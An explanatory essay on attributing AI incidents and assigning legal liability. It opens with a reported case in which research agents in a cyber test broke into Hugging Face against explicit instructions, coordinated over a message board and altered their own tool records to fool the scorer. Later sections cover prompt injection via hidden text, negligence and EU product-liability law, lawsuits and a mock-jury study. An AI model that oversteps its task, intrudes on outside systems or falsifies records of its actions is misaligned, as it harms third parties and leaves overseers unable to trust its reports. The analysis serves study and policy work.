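OpenAI had also instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside the task. Yet of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. This is strong evidence of a model fault, and it would fit both goal overreach and disregard of an instruction in the labelling guide described earlier.

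The messages complicate this a little, because agents received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the models to collaborate in certain cases. Under the vendors' rankings of authority, however, text that arrives through a tool does not count as an instruction. An investigator who had only the transcript of one agent that joined late would see outside text urging the agent to attack, followed by the attack, which looks exactly like an indirect prompt injection. Only the other transcripts show that another of OpenAI's agents had written the text.

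Some of the evidence was also unreliable because the agents had altered it. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record shows a different command from the one the agent ran. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not human investigators. More skilful alterations would have been harder to find. Investigators can't use tool records to check an agent's account of itself if the agent could rewrite those records.

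Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's cyber filters at first interfered with this work, as other providers' filters had at Hugging Face, and OpenAI supplied a version of the model without them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

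OpenAI also set the limits of the review. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI investigated properly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The review therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did that week, but only weak evidence of how OpenAI came to have such agents.

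### Earlier activity missing from OpenAI's report

凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in September an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May. The agents used the accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers thought this resembled an attempt to map the network but had no evidence that it led to a break-in. OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed the events of 13 May, and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found.

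The August report supports part of each account. Its entry for 13 May describes one agent that used one publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file, but does not mention a second account or any malformed files. Its entry for 26 May describes agents that found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the date and some misuse of credentials, but not everything Wiedermann-Moeller described. Its private message to Hugging Face suggests that it does not dispute the rest.

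Both OpenAI and the researchers say they found no sign that the May probing was part of the July attack, so it does not change the attribution, though it does affect how one judges the company. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the larger incident if it had noticed this behaviour in May. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

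凤凰网 also describes a case involving RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff learned that their own AI was responsible only after an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, discovered the activity. A developer may have the best records and still not know it needs to check them. Attorneys general from 15 US states have asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence about Hugging Face.

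### An attack for one company and a model fault for the other

After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face could still correctly call the event an external attack. Someone else's agents had used stolen credentials to enter its systems and copy private data, and none of its own AI systems had made a mistake. Its servers would have needed the same repairs if a criminal gang had sent the agents.

For OpenAI, the same event was a model fault. OpenAI had given its models an ordinary test, and they had done something harmful that it did not want. Nobody had jailbroken them or planted instructions in their tasks.

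Whether the intrusion was an attack or a model fault depends on whose system the question is about, so the two labels can both be correct. The two companies' insurers could classify the event differently, as with the sales agent that invented new bank details.

This also affects incident statistics. A catalogue that records only whether an incident had an attacker has to adopt one of the two companies' points of view. The Hugging Face case counts as an attack from the victim's point of view, but as an accident if an attack requires a person who meant harm. More cases like this would make the shares of attacks and accidents in different catalogues even harder to compare. A better record would name each affected system and label each one separately.

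An incident can involve more than two parties. In its 28 July update, OpenAI reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. To the owners of those accounts, the agents were also external intruders.

### Whether the model or the company was at fault

To measure the most that the models could do, OpenAI had deliberately run them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, and with a reduced tendency to refuse. That is a legitimate aim for a test, but it made containment depend much more on the test environment's boundary. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI states that the monitoring it uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

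The missing safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the attack, but not why the agents began it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." This is true of the goal, which OpenAI had set, but it describes the method poorly, because the instructions ruled out any approach except the specified one. Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's announcement, five weeks before Wijk and colleagues described those instructions.

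Much of the model's fault came from how OpenAI trained it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, which helps with hard tasks but is dangerous when a task is impossible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) as of security.

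The company is responsible for other mistakes, regardless of how one judges the model. Its staff let a test continue after the June alert, and it resumed cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Its incident responders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. Including impossible tasks was a more forgivable error, because the benchmark's developers did so by accident and it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

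The fault therefore lies with both, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Measuring this would require matched controls, such as running the same agents with solvable tasks or with the filters switched on. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The two models also cannot be compared without knowing how many agents of each kind could have joined.

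On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model, which took no part in the original attack, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. This suggests that replacing the research model would not have been enough, because the environment failed to contain a different model too. It does not rule out a fault in the models, since all three came from OpenAI and may share tendencies from training.

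Unlike the deployer in the payment case, OpenAI could not shift responsibility to another company by blaming the model, because it had trained the model, built the test environment and assigned the tasks itself. The attribution still affected what it had to repair. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also restricted the test environment's network access and began changing how it trains and monitors its models.

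## When an attacker's act relieves the developer or deployer of liability

OpenAI had no outsider to blame for the Hugging Face intrusion, but in the tampered invoice case, the payment agent's developer can argue that only the thief should be liable for the $50,000. The company that ran the agent can argue the same against anyone who sues it. Lawyers call a later act that ends an earlier party's liability a *superseding cause*. A crime can be one, but US courts make a large exception for crimes that the defendant should have guarded against. The European Union's new product liability rules leave even less room for this defense.

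### What a negligence claim requires

To win a negligence case, a claimant (the party suing) has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. US lawyers usually divide the claim into five elements. In this table, the company sues the developer.

| Element | Ambiguous invoice | Tampered invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the developer owe the company reasonable care? | Did that include protecting it from criminals? |
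| Breach | Did the developer test the agent on confusing invoices? | Did it test the agent on hidden instructions? |
| Factual cause | Would a better agent have asked which number was current? | Would a better agent have ignored the white text? |
| Scope of liability | Seldom in dispute | The main dispute, because a criminal came in between |
| Damage | $50,000 | $50,000 |

When no attacker is involved, the parties tend to argue about what the user authorised. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Its developer could argue that the request was loosely worded, but could not blame an attacker.

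For breach, many US judges use a rule of thumb that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier invented example, the weak model misdirected 30% of tampered invoices and the robust one 2%. If thieves tamper with one invoice in a thousand and each invoice is for $50,000, the weak model adds 0.001 × 0.28 × $50,000 = $14 of expected loss per invoice. By this rule, the developer was careless if the robust model would have cost less than $14 more per invoice.

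The company could have taken a cheaper precaution by phoning the supplier whenever an invoice gave new bank details. If a call costs $20 and one invoice in 50 gives new details, the calls cost an average of 40 cents per invoice. The thieves' role does not excuse anyone in this calculation, because more frequent attacks increase P and so increase the care the law requires.

The company's claim could fail on the duty element before the court considers the thief's role. Many US courts do not allow negligence or product liability claims between businesses over a purely financial loss, because they expect the parties to allocate that risk in their contract. The rules on attackers therefore matter most when an agent injures someone or damages property, though the payment case still shows how they work.

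### When a crime counts as a superseding cause

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that someone might take that opportunity.

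Under Section 449, if a defendant was careless because it failed to guard against a likely act, that act does not end its liability, even when the act is a crime. Otherwise a duty to lock a door would be worthless, because a burglary would always excuse the person who left it unlocked. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third), which covers physical and emotional harm, has a simpler rule that limits liability to harm resulting from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

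In litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001, claimants alleged that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that hijackers could not easily get through. Boeing argued that the hijackers' acts relieved it of liability. In 2003, a federal judge in New York let the claim proceed because a crash caused by hijackers breaking into the cockpit was a foreseeable danger.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the employer owed its staff reasonable care in storing the data on internet-connected computers, and that the hackers' crime did not cancel this duty. It also let the claim go ahead although the losses were purely financial. Neither case involved AI, and both rulings only allowed claims to continue, but their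 reasoning applies well to a hijacked payment agent.

White text in a document is a well-known attack. David C's example of a CV with hidden text dates from 2025. A developer that sells an agent for reading suppliers' invoices should expect some invoices to contain hidden instructions. If selling the weak model was careless, it was careless because thieves like this one exist, so under section 449 the theft does not relieve the developer of liability.

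Suppose instead that the thief encodes the instruction in the spacing between words, a method nobody has described, and fools every model on the market. The developer can argue that it could not have foreseen this. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. It was foreseeable that someone would hide an instruction in an invoice, but not that they would encode it in the spaces. Yao discusses a proposal to ask only whether failures of this general class were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not settle how to divide fault between several parties.

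The broad description seems right for deciding whether the thief's act was a superseding cause, because courts do not usually require a defendant to foresee exactly how harm will occur. The novelty of the method matters more to whether the developer breached its duty of care. A developer that had tested its agent against every published attack, and had limited what the agent could do, might not have been careless, in which case the negligence claim would fail whether or not the thief's act was a superseding cause.

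The novelty of an attack helps the company much less. Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays bills from its clients' accounts, and a client sues it for not phoning the supplier. The call would have stopped the theft whichever method the thief used, so the firm gains little by proving the method was new.

A criminal's act can still relieve a careless developer of liability. For example, a thief might exploit a payment agent's weakness to steal $50,000, buy a car with the money and hit a pedestrian. The accident might never have happened without the weakness, but the pedestrian has no claim against the developer because road accidents are not among the risks that make a payment agent unsafe. The developer is also not liable if the thief instead steals a clerk's password and orders the payment directly. That loss would have happened without the model's weakness, so the weakness is not a but-for cause.

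### Design defects and foreseeable misuse

A *defect* is a safety flaw in a product for which its maker can be liable without proof of carelessness. Any defect in the agent is a design defect, because every copy has the same weakness. Under the Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The law in California, where many AI companies are based, is more favourable to claimants. If a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

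Attacks fit this test the same way car crashes do. Since a federal appeals court's ruling in 1968, US courts have widely expected carmakers to design for collisions because collisions are foreseeable, even though nobody buys a car to crash it and another driver often causes the crash.

The company could propose two alternative designs for the payment agent. One uses a more robust model, which would probably have resisted the white text but, on the facts above, not the coded spacing. The other adds a small conventional program that compares the account number with a list of approved accounts and holds any payment to an unlisted account until a person confirms it. That program never reads the invoice, so hidden text cannot affect its check. It does delay payment whenever a supplier really does change banks.

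The second design may give less protection against an honest mistake. In the ambiguous invoice case, the account ending in 4471 used to belong to the supplier, so it could still be on the approved list. An alternative design has to prevent the loss that occurred, so a company that mistakes a model fault for an attack and proposes the wrong design could lose an otherwise good case.

Courts usually judge a design by what the maker could have known at the time of sale. A model that the developer runs on its own servers and changes every few weeks has no obvious date of sale. If a customer first used an agent in June and someone published an attack on it in October, it is unclear whether the attack counts as something the developer could have known about.

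*Misuse* means using a product in a way its maker did not intend. It does not defeat a claim if the maker should have foreseen it. For example, a chair has to hold someone who stands on it to change a light bulb. The misuse defence fits a jailbreak better than a prompt injection, in which the user has done nothing improper. Even for a jailbreak, the defence depends on foreseeability, and a developer that trained its model to resist a certain trick can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen someone trying it.

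Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously. They can still make other arguments about causation and foreseeability, including that someone else caused the harm. This gives developers in California another reason to want an incident classified as an attack.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

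The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses how third parties affect liability. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

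The new definition includes software. The European Union explains in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that this covers AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is outside the rules if its supplier does not offer it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for defects in that software.

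The Directive would not help the company that lost $50,000. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. It also excludes purely financial losses, so even a private individual whose agent paid a thief would probably have to rely on other laws.

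Suppose a man uses an agent at home to sort his email. A stranger sends him a message with an instruction, hidden in white text, to delete his family photographs, and the agent deletes them. He can claim the cost of recovering them, unless he has a backup that restores them for free.

Under the Directive, the seller of an agent counts as its manufacturer if it made the agent or put its own name on it. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent manufacturer's instructions. These rules generally don't cover a business that only uses someone else's agent, but a business that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

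Under Article 13, a court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. In the recitals, the Council of the European Union gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The email sender's act therefore does not reduce the liability of the agent's manufacturer to the man, however malicious the sender was.

This rule applies only if the product is defective, and a successful attack does not by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and the effect of the product's ability to learn after its release. The existence of a better product is not enough to show a defect, so a comparison with other agents would help the man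 but might not win his case.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault, for example by negligently failing to install a security update. A victim who only received an email did nothing wrong. A user who jailbreaks a model and is harmed has a weaker claim, although foreseeable use can include misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, but ignoring a clear warning might still be evidence of the user's fault.

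When an attack uses a new method, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If the email used the coded spacing, this defence would raise the same problem as in the United States, because the general weakness was known even though the particular trick was not. The relevant period can also include the time during which the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, so the defence would be hard to use for an attack that occurs months after someone publishes the method.

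Member states may remove this defence for certain types of product. Manufacturers can usually also defend themselves on the ground that the defect did not exist when they released the product, but not if the defect comes from software under their control or from a missing security update.

### Disclosure and presumptions of proof

The man has the empty folder that held the deleted photographs and perhaps the email, while the manufacturer has most of the logs. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile a new document from what it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

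Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a court cannot obtain the context window if nobody saved it. The Directive therefore also sets out when courts are to presume a defect or a causal link.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence after an order | Defect | The manufacturer withholds its record of the text the agent received |
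| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent lacks logging that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The agent deletes photographs when asked to sort email |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The agent is known to obey text in emails, and an email told it to delete files |
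| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Explaining the deletion would require an account of the model's inner workings |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The third is the most open to dispute for AI agents. The Council of the European Union's example of it is a glass bottle that explodes. A manufacturer would argue that an agent under attack is not in ordinary circumstances, and a claimant could answer that emails from strangers are ordinary input for an email agent.

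The last presumption was meant for technology like this. The recitals name machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. But the claimant must still show that the defect or causal link is likely. If the man can show only that his photographs disappeared while he had an agent running, that may not be enough.

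Under these rules, it matters less to the victim whether an attack or a model fault caused the harm. The man can argue that the agent was unsafe whether it obeyed a stranger or deleted the photographs unprompted. But if the manufacturer can show that the attack was extraordinarily skilful, it can argue that even a product as safe as the public is entitled to expect would have failed.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

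The best-known attempt to blame the user is OpenAI's defence in the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued the company in August 2025. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help write a note. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a *First Amended Complaint* whose claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

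In its response, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism). OpenAI also argued that he had worked around the safety filters (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected in a statement that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

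OpenAI's list combines arguments of very different strength. Whether a use is "unauthorized" depends on what the company permits. A ban in its terms is poor evidence that it could not foresee the banned use, since companies mostly ban what they expect people to do. Showing that the use was "unforeseeable" would answer a design claim. But the safety filters existed because OpenAI expected some users to talk about suicide, so it would have to argue that the user's way of getting past them was unforeseeable. Its account of what happened may also matter. OpenAI states in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selected portions of his chats that need more context, and that it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

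The attacker in this account is also the victim, so the rules on third parties do not apply directly. US courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions for defendants such as psychiatric hospitals that had a duty to prevent it. The family's case is stronger if a court sees ChatGPT's safeguards as part of a similar duty rather than as voluntary help. Even if the misuse defence does not defeat the claim entirely, a jury could still consider the victim's conduct when it divides the fault.

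No reported ruling has tested the defence. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California put Raine and other ChatGPT cases before one judge (*Order Re*, 2026). Swift reported in July that there were about two dozen such cases and that lawyers expected 50 or more (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex (*San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

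### The New York Times and the charge of manipulated prompts

OpenAI had made a related argument earlier, after The New York Times sued it and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times had attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In January 2024 OpenAI suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by including long extracts from the articles. In a court filing the next month, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results.

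OpenAI claimed that the complainant had produced the evidence by a method no ordinary reader would use. This differs from a superseding cause argument, which would claim that an outsider had come between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. Under the removal test, if ChatGPT reproduces an article only when the prompt already contains much of it, the prompt accounts for a good deal of the copying. That would weaken a claim that readers use ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper, but it would not rebut the separate claim that OpenAI copied the articles to train its models.

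In March 2025 the judge let the copyright claims continue without deciding whether the prompts were improper. OpenAI filed new answers in this and two related cases in December 2025 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI files amended answers to complaints in News MDL case*, 2025).

That month OpenAI was also resisting orders to hand over 20 million users' conversations. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) asked the district judge to overturn the orders, and the judge refused in January 2026. The publishers wanted the conversations partly to answer the accusation of hacking. Ordinary users' chats serve as a rough control for the newspaper's prompts. Copied passages in those chats would show that manipulation is not the whole explanation, while their near absence would make OpenAI's argument much stronger. No reported ruling has yet decided the point.

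### Users who attack other people

The cases closest to a true third-party crime are those in which a ChatGPT user hurt someone else. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

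These arguments correspond to the elements of negligence. The lack of a duty would end the case, whereas the lack of knowledge bears on foreseeability. Foreseeability again depends largely on how one describes the risk. OpenAI could not have named this gunman in advance, but it knew that some users would ask a chatbot about violence. The claimant would still have to show that the chatbot's answers made a difference to a man who may have already decided to attack.

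Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a California case in which the claimant blames ChatGPT for feeding a mentally ill man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. OpenAI's only argument for stopping the case was that it overlapped with one in a state court. In April 2026 the judge rejected that argument and allowed the case to proceed, but he did not rule on whether the killing was a superseding cause.

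### Questions that courts have yet to decide

No reported decision in the United States or the EU settles whether an outsider's prompt injection relieves an AI developer of liability. One reason may be that such cases are rare, and they account for few of the harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The victims are also often businesses, which tend to rely on their contracts and may settle privately. Existing law on hackers and hijackers suggests that an attack using a well-known method would not be a superseding cause, but a court would have to extend that law to a product whose makers openly admit they cannot fully secure it.

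US courts also have to settle whether a chatbot is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", and strict product liability traditionally does not cover services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about another teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That preliminary trial court ruling does not bind the judge in San Francisco.

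Two further defences could end some cases before a court considers misuse. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that others provide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) treats both as undecided for chatbots. They seem more applicable to harmful advice than to a misdirected payment, which is hard to describe as speech.

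In Europe, the Directive counts AI systems as products but excludes information, and its drafters did not specify which of the two a chatbot's dangerous answer is. It is also unclear how much resistance to hidden instructions the public is entitled to expect when every model sometimes follows them. These questions will take time to resolve because the new rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

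American rulings may come sooner. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five groups of private claimants filed new complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

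## Dividing fault among developer, deployer, user and victim

If an attacker's crime does not end the liability of the developer or the deployer, a court has to decide how much each pays. It also has to decide who covers the attacker's share, because the police may never find the attacker, or the attacker may have already spent the money.

### One loss under different rules

Suppose a thief hides an instruction in an invoice sent to the bookkeeping firm from the previous section. The firm's payment agent sends the thief $100,000 of one client's money, and the police never identify the thief. The client sues both the firm (the deployer) and the model's developer. Assume the court allows the claim even though the loss is purely financial. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the thief, 30% on the firm for not phoning the supplier about the new account, and 10% on the developer for selling a model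 that was easy to fool.

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only for its share of the fault. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. US courts traditionally used joint and several liability when the acts of several defendants combined to cause one harm, but many states have since limited it. Texas, for example, generally applies it only to a defendant with more than half of the fault.

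| Rule | Firm pays | Developer pays | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, thief has a share | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Several liability, thief has no share | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several only above 50%, thief has a share | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several only above 50%, thief has no share | Up to $100,000 | Up to $25,000 | $100,000 |

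When the thief is assigned no share, the remaining 40 points of fault are scaled up to 100%, so the firm's share rises from 30% to 75% and the developer's from 10% to 25%. This also puts the firm above the 50% threshold in a state like Texas. Joint and several liability is the harshest rule for the developer, because if the firm goes bankrupt, the developer pays for the whole loss despite having only 10% of the fault.

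Legal systems differ on whether to assign a share of fault to an absent or intentional wrongdoer. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's supreme court did not let a store reduce its liability by pointing to the fault of an unknown gunman who had shot a customer in its car park. A California appeal court had decided the opposite in *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), so a bar where a customer was assaulted paid only its own 20% share of the damages for pain and suffering. But California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as stolen money, so the bookkeeping client could still collect the full amount there.

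The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment takes a middle position, making a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from a particular intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The firm would owe up to $90,000 and the developer up to $70,000, though the client could not collect more than $100,000 in total. This seems the fairest of these rules for a hijacked agent, because the two companies' fault was failing to protect the client from thieves.

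A similar problem arises when the police catch a thief who has no money to pay a share of the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects US cases and statutes on unpaid shares and finds that most divide them among the other parties in proportion to fault. In one California case, two parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up bearing 20% and 80% of the loss.

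### When the victim is partly at fault

Under *comparative negligence*, a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. A few US states still use *contributory negligence*, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. Many states compromise by reducing the victim's compensation, but denying it entirely once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%.

Suppose the client had ignored a supplier's warning about fake invoices, and the jury assigned 60% of the fault to the thief, 20% to the client, and 10% each to the firm and the developer. Under comparative negligence, the client recovers $80,000 if liability is joint and several, but $20,000 if it is several. Under contributory negligence, the client recovers nothing in either case.

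Leaving the thief out fully compensated a blameless client, but what a careless client recovers depends on the state. The client's 20 points of fault become 50%, so the client recovers nothing in a state that bars victims at 50% and $50,000 in a state without a bar.

### Where mock jurors moved the AI's share

An AI system is not a legal person, so a real jury cannot give it a share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise give it. In their November 2026 experiment, 199 Americans each judged two of four invented lawsuits over a $100,000 loss:

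- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings, and an unknown scammer used one to get money from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the AI's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
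- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up his website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

In each case, one company had both developed and deployed the AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how their percentages would turn into money and could then change them once more.

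Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did this more often in the manuscript and deleted-data cases, where the AI had clearly helped cause the loss. Listing the AI on the form may have encouraged some people to blame it.

When the form no longer listed the AI, participants often shifted its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*, and they found it in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on which of two definitions they used. Three participants in the manuscript case started with the same percentages, so their answers show how the definitions differ.

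| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The higher figure assumes that the company should take on all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. By that standard, only participant A avoided leakage. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both.

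The lower figure allows for people who simply scaled up everyone's share to reach 100% again, as participant B did. Only shifts beyond that count, like those of participant C, who more than doubled the victim's share and even lowered the company's. There were 26 such answers out of 95. (Two answers had put all the fault on the AI, which left nothing to scale up.)

The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that removing the AI as an option biases people against victims and users, because the 73% also depends on a view about who ought to answer for an AI system, which a reader may not share. Neither figure has a comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some of the changes may come from people reconsidering the case. Still, in a real trial under comparative negligence, participant C's change would have cost the author $15,000.

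The experiment is less informative about attackers because the form for the kidnapping case did not list the scammer, so nobody could give him a share. The 60% that the invented jury gave the thief is therefore only an assumption.

### Whether legal thresholds changed the verdicts

A juror who feels sorry for a victim might adjust the percentages of fault to get around a harsh rule. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught a third of the participants only rules under which payments change gradually. The others learned one rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or a bar on recovery at 50% fault. An on-screen calculator showed the dollar payments under each division of fault.

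None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that was never told of one.

The few people whose answers crossed the 50% threshold did not mention the money in their explanations. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar on recovery, and otherwise repeated their earlier reasons. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% on the assumption that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the story. A judge reading such explanations could not tell whether the juror had reconsidered the facts or worked backwards from the payment.

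The experiment was a weak test of some of the rules. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the answers started in the range where the researchers expected the threshold to matter. Best and Donohue's 2012 comparison of real juries, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where doing so would bar the claim. The states in that study may have differed in other ways, but I would not assume from the experiment that real jurors ignore thresholds.

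### Judgments of the user, the AI and the developer

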